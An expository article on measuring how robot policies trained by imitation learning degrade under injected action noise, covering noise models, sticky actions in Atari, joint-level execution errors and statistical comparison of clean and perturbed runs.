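# Testing imitation-learned policies with action noise

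## Imitation learning, action noise and the question the test answers

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or computer program learns a skill from recordings of an expert performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to program. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) surveys applications ranging from acrobatic flight with model helicopters to tying surgical knots. A program trained this way can match its expert in ordinary trials and still fail when something pushes it slightly off course. Researchers can look for that weakness with an action-noise test, in which they add small random changes to the program's actions while it works and record how much worse it does.

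A robot acts in a loop. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and chooses an action, such as a torque for each motor. The action changes the state of the environment, meaning the positions and speeds of everything in it, and the new state produces the next observation. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, usually a neural network. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the robot's actions affect the data its sensors collect next. A mistake therefore hurts the robot's performance in the step where it happens and may hurt it more in the situations that follow.

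The expert is the human or program whose behaviour the demonstrations record, and the imitator is the policy trained on them. An episode, or rollout, is one run of a policy from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. If the environment assigns a numerical reward at each step, the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode's $T$ steps, $R = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}$. If the task is either done or not done, such as placing a cup on a shelf, researchers report the success rate, which is 86% for a policy that completes the task in 43 of 50 episodes. The imitator is normally trained without the true reward, which experimenters use only to score the result.

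### Two ways to imitate

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. Each demonstration supplies pairs of a state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the expert took there, and training adjusts the policy $\pi$ until its predictions match, for instance by minimising the sum of the squared errors $\|a_t - \pi(s_t)\|^2$. The method uses no reinforcement learning, and the imitator need not act in the environment until training ends. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following system that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1980s. According to Osa and colleagues, its network had an input layer of 30 by 32 units, one hidden layer of five units and 30 outputs, and drove a vehicle across North America. The method's weakness is that it fits the policy only to situations the expert encountered. Gammelli and colleagues use the term covariate shift for the mismatch between those situations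 and the ones the imitator meets once it acts for itself, where small errors can compound.

Adversarial imitation learning uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in which a policy acts, collects rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Demonstrations carry no rewards, so the method constructs them with a classifier. The classifier trains on pairs of state and action, some from the expert and some from the imitator's own rollouts, and the imitator earns reward when the classifier misclassifies its behaviour as the expert's. The best-known version is GAIL, introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). It aims to match the expert's whole distribution of states and actions, whereas behavioural cloning matches one action at a time. GAIL requires the imitator to practise in the environment, and in Ho and Ermon's experiments it needed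 about as much interaction as the expert had needed to learn the task from the true reward. After training, practitioners usually discard the classifier and keep only the network that maps observations to actions. Behavioural cloning produces the same kind of network, so the same noise test works for both methods.

### Five meanings of noise

Robotics papers use the word "noise", and even the phrase "action noise", for random disturbances that enter at quite different places.

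The test adds random noise to each action after the policy chooses it, so the policy outputs $a_t$ but the environment receives $a_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) calls this motor noise and includes it because imperfect hardware may make a real robot move slightly differently from how its policy proposed. The paper uses independent Gaussian noise for each dimension of the action, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 1.0, but other faults call for other noise models.

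Under action noise, the policy still observes accurately where the disturbance has put the robot and may correct for it, whereas under observation noise it acts on a false reading. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a separate experiment for each. In one, saved policies choose actions from noisy observations. In the other, they choose from the current state, and Gaussian noise then alters the chosen action, which is clipped to the range from −1 to 1. In *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) found that GAIL policies do well with accurate observations and poorly with corrupted ones, but they explicitly left action noise out of their study, so their result is not evidence about it.

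Yu, Han and Tsang (2024) use "action noise" in *USN* to mean wrong labels in the demonstrations. In their example, an amateur annotator looks at a confusing picture of a road junction and marks the wrong driving command. The policy learns from such errors during training, but there need not be any noise in the actions it takes at test time.

Reinforcement learning uses exploration noise to make a policy try actions it would not otherwise choose, so that training can discover better ones. In the simplest form, which Gammelli and colleagues set as an exercise, the program takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$. Yu and colleagues note that many algorithms add Gaussian noise when actions are continuous. Motor noise in a test can have the same formula, but the tester keeps the policy's weights fixed instead of using the noise for further learning.

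A clean run is one without *added* action noise, but the policy itself may still be random. A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random numbers and refining them over several steps, so every run contains that starting noise. Any policy that draws its actions at random from a distribution also has randomness in every run.

*DART* (2017) proposes adding noise to the expert's actions while recording demonstrations, so that the data simulate errors the robot will later make. This technique is easy to confuse with the test because the noise enters the control loop at the same point, but its purpose is to train a better imitator.

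### What a clean score leaves out

The test runs the same policy on the same tasks with and without action noise and compares the results. Let $J(0)$ be the average return or success rate in clean runs, and $J(\sigma)$ the same average in runs with noise level $\sigma$. The policy's brittleness at that level is the difference, $J(0) - J(\sigma)$. Brittleness is always defined for a stated kind and amount of noise, because a policy that withstands a brief disturbance may still fail under constant noise.

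A high score in a test without noise can hide brittleness, because a good imitator stays close to the states its expert visited and the score doesn't measure what it would do elsewhere. For example, two lane-keeping policies might agree perfectly at the centre of the road, but half a metre to the side, one steers back and the other steers further out. Both would drive a kilometre faultlessly without noise, and it would take a slight random tug on the wheel to tell them apart. Robohub's *DART noise injection for robust imitation learning* describes this problem in ALVINN, which would drift towards the side of the road and fail to recover because the human driver had always kept to the centre, leaving no examples of recovery in the data.

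Qi and colleagues measured the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their GAIL policies, trained on four demonstrations, averaged a return of 3506 in clean runs, 98% of the expert's 3570. Motor noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ cut the average to 2572, and $\sigma = 0.2$ cut it to 1360, a loss of 61% that the clean score gave no sign of. The method Qi and colleagues proposed adds a planner to GAIL, which simulates several candidate actions before each step and picks the most promising. It outscored plain GAIL by only 4% in clean runs but by 25% at $\sigma = 0.1$. The size of that second gap is uncertain because the averages come from only five training runs and the spread is wide (±1008 for plain GAIL at $\sigma = 0.1$).

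A policy's score may drop only slightly under noise because it was already low. In the same Hopper experiment, behavioural cloning scored 127 in clean runs and 114 at $\sigma = 0.1$. It was hardly brittle by the definition above, but it could barely hop even without noise. A report of brittleness should therefore include the clean score.

A large loss under noise may not be caused by imitation. Enough noise will make any controller fail, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, and some tasks leave little margin for error. To account for this, testers can run a reference controller, usually the expert, under the same noise and subtract its loss from the imitator's. The difference is the excess loss. Qi and colleagues don't report the expert's results under noise on Hopper, so it is unclear how much of the 934 points that GAIL lost at $\sigma = 0.1$ is excess. The loss would mostly reflect a hard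 task if the expert also lost 900 points, but all of it would be excess if the expert lost none.

Action noise does not always reduce an expert's performance. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) reports testing trained experts under Gaussian action noise in simulated tasks that included a pendulum, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. Performance did not drop significantly in at least seven of nine cases, even when the noise came close to the radius of the action space. An expert's performance under noise is therefore worth measuring rather than assuming.

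The phrase "unperturbed model" can spoil the comparison, since it has two senses. It can mean the same policy in clean runs, or a second policy that someone trained without noise. Both senses turn up in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation* (2016), a study of a robot hand. One of its plots shows an "unperturbed trajectory", while the experiment around it sets a controller trained with noisy starting states against one trained without them. (The controller trained without noise dropped the object in 4 of 20 test trials.) Qi and colleagues also trained a second GAIL model, with noise added to the demonstration data, and their Hopper scores show how the two comparisons differ:

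| Policy | Clean runs | Motor noise, σ = 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 3506 | 2572 | 934 |
| GAIL trained on noisy demonstrations | 3602 | 2716 | 886 |

The scores in each row show how brittle one policy is, and those in each column compare two training recipes, which differ by 96 points in clean runs and by 144 under noise. Subtracting plain GAIL's perturbed score from the other model's clean score gives 1030, which combines the effects of noise and training recipe without measuring either one separately. Unless stated otherwise, "unperturbed" means the same policy in clean runs.

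### Fragile policies and unstable training

Critics of imitation learning make two complaints that are often treated as one. The first is that the trained policy is fragile, meaning that its performance collapses when its actions are disturbed, with its weights held fixed. Researchers test for this by varying the noise applied to one finished policy. The second is that training is unstable, meaning that a different training seed (the random number that fixes initialisation and sampling) or a slightly earlier stopping point produces a policy of quite different quality. Researchers test for this without adding noise, by comparing many policies from different seeds or from successive checkpoints (copies saved during training).

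Complaints about instability or noise can concern either a finished policy or its training, and the two are easy to confuse. Robohub calls ALVINN's policy "unstable" because the car drifted and could not recover, which describes the finished policy. When Gammelli and colleagues warn of "extremely noisy updates" in reinforcement learning, they mean training. Qi and colleagues make both complaints. They call imitation policies very brittle under small disturbances at test time, and they also argue that the reinforcement-learning step in GAIL tends to stop short of the best policy, partly because the reward keeps changing as the classifier trains. To support the second complaint, they show that in three simulated tasks the finished classifier gave the expert's behaviour and the imitator's noticeably different rewards. That difference is a sign of incomplete optimisation, but it doesn't show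 how the policy would respond to a disturbance. Nor can the motor-noise scores establish whether the reinforcement-learning step caused the fragility.

Training can be unstable even without reinforcement learning. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) reports experiments with plain behavioural cloning on simulated control tasks, in a setting made as easy as possible. The imitation loss, meaning the error in predicting the expert's actions, remained stable throughout, but the return in rollouts oscillated during training, even from one update to the next. Performance varied erratically between models with nearly the same weights.

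The two problems may well share a cause. A slight change in the weights changes the actions slightly, and the loop between policy and environment can magnify that change much as it magnifies added noise. Either problem can still occur without the other, since training that varies widely may end on a robust policy, and perfectly repeatable training may produce the same fragile policy every time. A drop in one trained policy's performance under action noise is evidence about that policy. Showing that a training method generally produces fragile policies requires testing policies from several seeds.

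## Choosing how to perturb the actions

Qi and colleagues used independent Gaussian noise, but a tester can also simulate a worn joint, a late command or a sudden knock. The table lists eight noise models. In the formulas, $a_t$ is again the action the policy outputs at step $t$, $\tilde a_t$ is the action the environment executes, and the subscript $i$ marks one component of an action, such as the command for one direction of movement.

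| Noise model | Executed action $\tilde a_t$ | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $a_t + \varepsilon_t$, with $\varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ | Vibration, irregular motor response |
| Uniform | $a_t + \varepsilon_t$, with each $\varepsilon_{t,i} \sim \mathcal{U}(-w, w)$ | The same, with a hard limit on size |
| Constant bias | $a_t + b\mathbf{1}$ at every step | Wear, calibration drift |
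| Spikes | $a_{t,i} \pm c$ with probability $p$, otherwise $a_{t,i}$ | Surges in the control signal, jolts |
| Single impulse | $a_t + c$ at step $t_0$, otherwise $a_t$ | One knock |
| Random replacement | a uniformly random action with probability $p$, otherwise $a_t$ | A slip, a corrupted command |
| Sticky actions | $\tilde a_{t-1}$ with probability $\varsigma$, otherwise $a_t$ | A command that sometimes takes effect late |
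| Delay | $a_{t-d}$ | Lag in communication or processing |

### Adding noise to the action

Gaussian noise makes most disturbances small and a few large, with no upper limit, whereas uniform noise stays between $-w$ and $w$. The two can be compared by standard deviation, which is $\sigma$ for Gaussian noise and $w/\sqrt{3}$ for uniform noise. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested both on vision-language-action models (VLAs), large robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to actions. With actions scaled from −1 to 1, it used $\sigma = 0.3$ for the Gaussian noise and $w = 0.04$ for the uniform noise. The uniform noise therefore had a standard deviation of 0.023, a thirteenth of the Gaussian's. Because the sizes differ so much, you could learn little about which shape of noise does more harm by comparing a policy's scores under the two.

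A constant bias adds the same offset at every step. Guo and colleagues use an offset of 0.03 to imitate actuator wear and joints whose zero point has shifted. They add it to every component of the action, so the bias always points in the same direction, and a policy may cope better with that direction than with its opposite. Drawing a new direction for each episode avoids this problem.

Spikes leave most actions unchanged and change a few drastically. In the same study, each action component has a 5% chance per step of jumping by 1, which is half the full range. An arm with seven components therefore has a 30% chance ($1 - 0.95^7$) of at least one spike at any step, and an episode of 220 steps contains about 77 spikes. The printed formula takes the sign of each spike from a random number between 0 and 1, so every spike is positive. Producing spikes in both directions requires drawing the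 sign separately.

An impulse disturbs the policy once, at a known moment, so the tester can follow one recovery from start to finish. Under continuous noise, a new disturbance arrives before the policy has dealt with the last one. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a single impulse of 0.15 or 0.30 at step 50 to test recovery from a local deviation. A drawback of fixing the step is that the same impulse can hit different policies at different stages of the task. At step 50, a fast policy may already have grasped the object while a slow one is still reaching for it.

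### Replacing, repeating and delaying actions

Random replacement suits discrete actions such as joystick moves, where adding 0.1 to "left" has no meaning. Game theorists call this kind of accidental move a "trembling hand". The probability $p$ applies at every step, so even a small value disturbs nearly every long episode. With $p = 0.01$ and 1,000 steps, an episode contains 10 random actions on average, and the chance that it contains none is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. Leaving half the episodes undisturbed requires $p \approx 0.0007$. For continuous actions, Guo and colleagues use a harsher variant that replaces a component of the action with an extreme value, again with a probability of 5%.

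Sticky actions repeat the previously executed action with probability $\varsigma$. If the policy keeps choosing the same new action, the chance that the old one runs for exactly $k$ more steps is $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. With $\varsigma = 0.25$, the new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one step late 19% of the time and two steps late 5% of the time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) proposed sticky actions as a standard. It prints this formula with $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ swapped, which does not fit the paper's definition of sticky actions.

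Delay postpones every action by $d$ steps, so the tester has to supply a filler, such as a zero action, for the first $d$ steps. Chen and colleagues compared delays of one or two steps with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.05$ and $0.10$, using policies from two adversarial imitation methods that train inside a learned model of the environment. With the older method, a simulated one-legged robot that had to stand scored 906 in clean runs, 863 under noise and 409 under delay. A two-legged runner scored 421, 402 and 133 in the same three conditions. In a drawer-opening task, however, delay cut the same method's success only from 100% to 95%, probably because a legged robot can fall before a delayed correction takes effect, while a drawer stays in place. These are averages over three training seeds, so the small differences mean little. Still, a tester who had tried only Gaussian noise would have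 called both legged policies robust.

### Why Atari researchers adopted sticky actions

In Atari 2600 games, a memorised list of joystick moves can beat a program that responds to the screen. The console had no source of random numbers, so in the Arcade Learning Environment, a test suite that runs these games on an emulator, nearly every game starts in the same state each time, and the same moves always lead to the same outcome.

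Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. The Brute stores the sequences of moves it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally making a random move to look for a better sequence. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a reinforcement-learning program that chooses its moves from the screen. With $\varsigma = 0.25$, the Brute's average dropped to 148, while DQN scored 687. In Asterix the Brute fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

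Machado and colleagues measured these drops by repeating the whole experiment with sticky actions switched on and averaging the last 100 episodes of training. Each pair of figures therefore compares two training runs, so the drops don't show brittleness as defined earlier. They also reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that comes closer to measuring it. Game-playing networks that had memorised their moves did much worse under several mild kinds of randomness. Networks that had trained with random perturbations scored lower in the deterministic games, but their scores fell less under randomness.

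None of these programs learned by imitation, but an imitator can exploit determinism in the same way. If the demonstrations come from a deterministic simulator with a single starting state, a policy that has learned little more than the order of the expert's actions can get a perfect score without noise by replaying them. Sticky actions quickly expose such a policy, since one repeated action puts the sequence out of step with the environment.

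Some researchers were already starting each game with a random number of idle moves, or from a random point in a human's game. But everything after the start remained deterministic, and methods like the Brute still did well. Replacing actions at random defeats memorisation, but it can be unfairly harsh. In Q\*bert, whose hero hops around a pyramid, a single wrong move can send him over the edge. Sticky actions only prolong a move that the program itself chose, and the program can usually cut it short by sending another. A random delay is harsher than sticky actions because the old move continues until the delay has passed, whatever the program sends in the meantime.

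Sticky actions can change scores greatly, and possibly rankings too. They are on by default in Dopamine, Google's software framework for reinforcement-learning research. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) compared four programs under the settings of their original papers and under the new defaults. In Space Invaders the order stayed much the same. In Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the original settings, but IQN led under the defaults. The defaults also changed how much the programs explored and when an episode ended, so sticky actions may not explain the reversal.

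### Scale, clipping and timing

The same noise level can disturb two robots by different amounts. *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the controller in LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks, turns an action of 1 into 5 cm of movement or 0.5 radians of rotation. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ therefore typically shifts the commanded movement by 1.5 cm along each axis and 8.6° about each axis, 20 times a second. Percentages are ambiguous too. Guo and colleagues describe noise of 0.05 as 2.5% of the full range from −1 to 1, but it is 5% of the largest possible action. A report should therefore also give the noise in physical units. It should also say whether noise was added to the gripper command, which in LIBERO is either −1 or 1. If the controller uses only the sign, Gaussian noise of 0.3 will almost never change the command,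 but a random flip may make the robot drop what it is holding.

Clipping changes the noise further. Many simulators accept only actions within fixed limits, so *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* clips its noisy actions. If a policy outputs 1, the upper limit, clipping removes all upward noise but keeps the downward noise. At $\sigma = 0.3$, the executed action averages $1 - \sigma/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.88$, so the noise now biases actions towards the middle of the range, and its spread shrinks by about 40%. A policy that often acts at the limits therefore receives different noise from one that takes smaller actions, even at the same $\sigma$. Logging the executed actions shows how much noise was actually applied.

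Random errors and constant errors also build up at different rates. Suppose each action commands a displacement and nothing corrects the errors. Independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ partly cancel, so the typical drift after $n$ steps is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, while a constant bias $b$ produces a drift of $bn$. With the values that Guo and colleagues chose, both drifts are about 3 after 100 steps ($0.3 \times \sqrt{100}$ and $0.03 \times 100$), or 15 cm on LIBERO's scale, although the bias is only a tenth the size of the noise. The Gaussian drift is twice the bias drift after 25 steps and half of it after 400. If the policy instead removes 10% of its position error at every step, the bias leads to a steady offset of 0.3, while the Gaussian noise makes the robot's position vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

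A simple way to control how long the noise persists is to use $\varepsilon_t = \rho\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the first error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives independent noise, $\rho = 1$ gives a random bias that stays fixed for the whole episode, and values in between give noise that persists for a while. The tester can vary $\rho$ without changing the typical size of the error.

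Many robot policies choose several actions at once. In the simulations of Lee and colleagues, the VLAs plan 50 steps, execute the first five and then take a new observation. A tester can draw fresh noise for each step or hold one value for a whole block. Holding it for five steps multiplies the drift by $\sqrt{5}$, from 3 to 6.7 in the example above. Executing actions in blocks also delays any correction, because the policy cannot respond until the current block ends. The same choice arises with sticky actions when a program picks a move only once every four video frames. Machado and colleagues apply the repeat probability to each frame, so at $\varsigma = 0.25$ the old move fills all four frames only 0.4% of the time. Applying it once per decision would replace a quarter of all decisions with the old move.

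Some policies take their own recent actions as an input, so the tester has to decide whether to feed back the action the policy chose or the one that was executed. With independent noise, the executed action doesn't help the policy predict the next disturbance. With a constant bias, the policy could use the executed action to work out the offset and subtract it. With sticky actions, the executed action is the one that may be repeated, and a policy that receives only its own commands has to infer it from the screen. The input should match what the policy received in training. Otherwise the test changes the policy's observations as well as its actions.

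### Execution errors on real robots

Gaussian noise has the same distribution whether an arm is still or moving, empty or loaded, but Lee and colleagues argue that real execution errors, the differences between commanded and executed motion, depend on the robot's current state and how it has just moved. They add that the same joint error moves the hand differently in different poses, an effect that noise added to the hand's command cannot reproduce. They instead propose RoboStress, a simulated benchmark that introduces four kinds of error in the joints.

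Friction is strongest when a joint is barely moving. RoboStress represents it as a torque

$$\eta = -\operatorname{sgn}(\dot q)\left[F_c + (F_s - F_c)\,e^{-(\dot q/v_s)^2}\right] - \mu \dot q,$$

where $\dot q$ is the joint's speed, $F_s$ the friction near standstill, $F_c$ the lower friction once it moves, $v_s$ the speed that governs the change from one to the other, and $\mu$ a coefficient for resistance that grows with speed. Small, slow commands suffer most, including the fine adjustments a robot makes just before grasping.

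Gravity errors arise because the controller cancels the arm's weight using an estimate. If the estimate is wrong, or the hand holds an unknown load, a torque of $\beta g(q)$ remains, where $g(q)$ is the gravity torque the controller calculates for joint angles $q$ and $\beta$ is the fractional error, nominally 5% to 10%.

Backlash comes from the gap between gear teeth. When a motor reverses, it turns a little before the arm follows. If $m_t$ is the motor's angle, $l_t$ the angle of the arm segment it drives and $B$ half the gap, then

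$$l_t = \begin{cases} m_t - B & \text{if } m_t - l_{t-1} > B,\\ m_t + B & \text{if } m_t - l_{t-1} < -B,\\ l_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The term $l_{t-1}$ makes the error depend on history, because the same motor angle can leave the arm in different places depending on the direction it came from.

Compliance is the bending of a joint under load. The deflection $\eta$ follows the equation of a damped spring, $M\ddot\eta + D\dot\eta + K\eta = -\tau$, where $M$ is the joint's effective inertia, $D$ its damping, $K$ its stiffness and $\tau$ the load torque. A sudden change in load can make the arm overshoot and oscillate.

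RoboStress adds the friction and gravity errors to the motor torques, and the backlash and compliance errors to the joint angles, 500 times a second. The policy still receives accurate observations of the result, as in an ordinary action-noise test. Seven scenarios strengthen some of the errors and leave the rest at nominal values. At full strength, friction doubles, backlash grows fifteenfold (to about 0.75° either side in the four joints nearest the base), stiffness falls to a fifth, and the gravity error quadruples.

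Lee and colleagues tested four versions of two VLAs, π0.5 and π0, on 40 LIBERO tasks. The first was the unchanged base model. They fine-tuned the second with Gaussian noise on the hand's commands ($\sigma$ up to 0.05), and the third with RobustVLA, Guo and colleagues' method, which trains against the most damaging disturbance within a small limit. The fourth, their own self-compensating version, keeps learning during deployment. It measures how the executed motion differed from the command, subtracts that difference from the command to get a corrected target, and adjusts a small set of added weights towards that target. The table gives success rates in per cent, with π0.5 before the slash and π0 after it.

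| Scenario | Strengthened errors | Base | Gaussian-trained | RobustVLA | Self-compensating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 97.0 / 91.1 | 97.1 / 90.5 | 96.6 / 92.0 | 95.8 / 92.6 |
| Heavy Payload | Gravity and compliance, while grasping | 44.1 / 42.3 | 42.1 / 32.0 | 38.9 / 30.9 | 56.8 / 42.8 |
| Thermal Drift-Stribeck | Friction, rising over the episode | 54.1 / 46.1 | 54.6 / 46.3 | 55.9 / 46.0 | 60.5 / 50.6 |
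| Thermal Drift-Backlash | Backlash, rising over the episode | 83.4 / 75.5 | 84.5 / 77.3 | 83.1 / 77.3 | 84.8 / 78.8 |
| Aged Transmission | Friction and backlash | 33.2 / 26.8 | 39.7 / 22.9 | 40.2 / 23.8 | 41.8 / 28.9 |
| Aged Joint-Uniform | Friction, backlash and compliance, all joints | 29.5 / 23.0 | 36.0 / 22.4 | 33.8 / 20.0 | 38.6 / 24.0 |
| Aged Joint-Shoulder | The same, three joints near the base | 43.9 / 34.5 | 46.4 / 32.9 | 43.0 / 31.5 | 51.2 / 39.2 |
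| Aged Joint-Elbow | The same, elbow only | 55.6 / 43.9 | 54.0 / 44.5 | 53.9 / 42.2 | 62.3 / 44.9 |
| Average of the seven | | 49.1 / 41.7 | 51.0 / 39.8 | 49.8 / 38.8 | 56.6 / 44.2 |

The losses look large, and part of each comes from ordinary imperfections in the simulated arm rather than from the fault the scenario is named after. This is because the clean condition switches off all four errors, while every scenario keeps at least the nominal amount of each.

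The benchmark's best evidence against simple noise is that the size of an error did not predict its harm. In Aged Transmission, the gap between π0's commanded and executed motion averaged 39% of the command's size, and the policy succeeded in only 27% of episodes. In Thermal Drift-Backlash, the gap was larger, at 46%, but the policy succeeded in 76% of episodes, so no single value of $\sigma$ could represent both conditions.

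A comparison with a physical arm also favours RoboStress, though not decisively. Lee and colleagues replayed a recorded pick-and-place movement three times on an arm carrying a bowl with 1 kg of weights, and measured how far the hand strayed from an unloaded replay. They adjusted the Heavy Payload model to match these measurements, then replayed the task in simulation from ten starting layouts, once with the adjusted model and once with Gaussian noise at the level of the RobustVLA evaluation. The adjusted model reproduced the rise in deviation after the grasp, and its curve lay closer to the real one. But we would expect a closer match, because they had fitted that model to the real arm and had not fitted the Gaussian noise. A fairer comparison would tune $\sigma$ as well, and perhaps switch the noise on only after the grasp. Even so, independent noise of constant strength does not change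 at the grasp, whatever its $\sigma$.

Training on synthetic noise gave mixed results in the benchmark. Gaussian noise raised π0.5's average by two points and lowered π0's by two. Under Heavy Payload, π0's success fell from 42% to 32% with Gaussian training and to 31% with RobustVLA. Resistance to one kind of disturbance evidently doesn't always transfer to another.

Noise training with RobustVLA looked better on physical robots than on the benchmark. Lee and colleagues tested two arms of the same model, one new and one a year old, on four tasks with 25 episodes each. Averaged over the tasks, RobustVLA beat the base policy by 7 to 11 points in all four combinations of arm and VLA, and by 49.5% to 41% when the combinations were pooled. However, it did worse on some individual tasks, and each average comes from only 100 episodes. Self-compensation reached 71% to 76%.

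This disagreement weakens the claim that a more detailed simulator is a better guide to real performance. It is also hard to tell whether a real worn arm would behave like Aged Transmission or much more mildly. The gap between command and motion was 33% of the command on the new arm and 35% on the old one, so a year's use had added little. But Lee and colleagues measured the physical arms in joint angles and the simulated arm by the movement of its hand, and they warn that the two sets of percentages are not on a common scale. The figures for the new arm also mean that a "clean" run on hardware contains sizeable execution errors before the tester adds any noise.

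### When simple noise is the better choice

Independent noise is still useful for testing whether a policy can recover at all. A policy that has memorised a sequence, or has never learned to steer back, will fail under crude disturbances as well as realistic ones. To use Gaussian noise, a tester only needs to know the range of the robot's actions, whereas RoboStress has nine parameters for each of seven joints. The tester can therefore apply Gaussian noise to a new simulated task in minutes and make the test harder by raising one number.

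Independent noise also makes policies easier to compare. It doesn't depend on the policy's behaviour, so the tester can generate it in advance and add the same sequence to every policy's actions, although clipping may still alter what each one receives. In RoboStress, by contrast, the errors depend on how the arm moves, so a slow policy and a fast one experience different friction, and their scores reflect both the disturbance each received and how well it coped.

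To predict how a policy will do on a particular robot, the tester needs to choose a noise model by recording commanded and executed motion on that robot for a few dozen episodes. If the average error between the two is well away from zero, that suggests a bias. If each error resembles the one before it, that suggests persistent noise with a high $\rho$. If the errors appear mainly when a joint reverses, or only after the gripper has closed, none of the eight simple models will reproduce them, and the tester needs a joint-level simulation or the robot itself.

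## Comparing perturbed and clean runs

A policy's clean and perturbed scores may differ partly by chance, since success rates vary between batches of episodes, and partly because noise makes the task harder for any controller. The procedure below uses matched runs, a reference controller and an uncertainty estimate to separate these effects from brittleness.

### Running the test

The tester first freezes the policy's weights and the settings around them, such as how often the policy acts and how many past observations it receives. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that changing either of these two settings alters the system under evaluation.

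The tester should also choose a checkpoint before seeing any test scores. *SuperSuit* (2026), a study of mobile manipulation, ran three checkpoints of each policy for 20 trials per task and reported the best one, acknowledging that this biases the success rates upwards. In a noise test, picking the checkpoint with the best clean score would also exaggerate the drop in performance under noise, because part of that score is luck that may not recur in the perturbed runs.

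The tester writes down the tasks, start states, noise level and number of episodes before the first episode. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study of two-armed robots, draws new start states in simulation from the same distribution as the training data, so its policies cannot benefit from having seen a particular layout. The choice of tasks can also decide a comparison. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked more than 55 language models on each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks from a benchmark of eight, and six different models came first depending on the selection.

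The policy then runs twice from each start state, once clean and once with noise. In simulation, reusing the random seed restores the start state exactly, but the two runs may still differ for reasons other than the noise. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, for example, the simulator is deterministic for a given seed, but the policies, which run on graphics processors, are not. Repeating the clean runs from the same start states would show how often the outcome changes without added noise.

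On a physical robot, the tester has to rebuild each start by hand. The same study shows the operator a picture of the desired scene laid over the live camera image, and the operator moves the objects until the two match. All the policies under comparison run from that start, in random order, before the operator sets up the next one. Random order helps because lighting and hardware change during the day, so running every clean episode first would give the clean runs a fresher robot. The operators also do not know which policy is running. Blinding is harder in a noise test because a shaking arm reveals the condition, but someone else can judge success from the final scene. When other reviewers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts on the physical robots, they disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

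The reference controller runs from the same starts and with the same noise sequences as the policy. To draw conclusions about a training method, the tester repeats these runs with policies from several training seeds. The records should include every episode's outcome. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a study of robot policies, notes that a matched analysis of its results would need per-scenario outcomes, which it does not report.

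### Measures of loss

The absolute loss, $L = J(0) - J(\sigma)$, is the brittleness defined earlier. When $J$ is a success rate in percent, $L$ is the number of extra failures per 100 attempts. The share retained, $J(\sigma)/J(0)$, is the fraction of clean performance that remains under noise.

The drop in percentage points and the share of successes retained can lead to different conclusions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot policies on LIBERO tasks with disturbances that began during the episode, such as moved objects, camera faults and disrupted actions. The success rate of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, fell from 64.6% to 36.4%, and that of one version of OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant, fell from 92.5% to 64.3%. Both lost 28.2 points, but OpenVLA retained 56% of its successes and OpenVLA-OFT retained 70%. The drop in points is more useful for estimating the cost of additional failures,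 and the share retained is more useful for judging how well a skill withstands disturbance.

A small absolute loss can hide a fault in the clean runs. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models*, a study of two-armed robots, reports that one policy never left its initial pose in 89 of 200 simulated episodes under ordinary conditions. The problem disappeared when the experimenters changed those conditions. Action noise might free a stuck policy in the same way, and the successes it added would then offset the failures it caused.

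The share retained is unreliable when the clean score is low. In the Hopper experiment by Qi and colleagues, the cloned policy that could barely hop retained 90% of its return at $\sigma = 0.1$, while GAIL retained 73%. The zero point of a return is also arbitrary, so a fall from −200 to −400 gives a share of 200%. One remedy is to rescale returns between two reference points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual scale for Atari games, on which a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 1. For an imitator, the expert's clean return can replace the human's.

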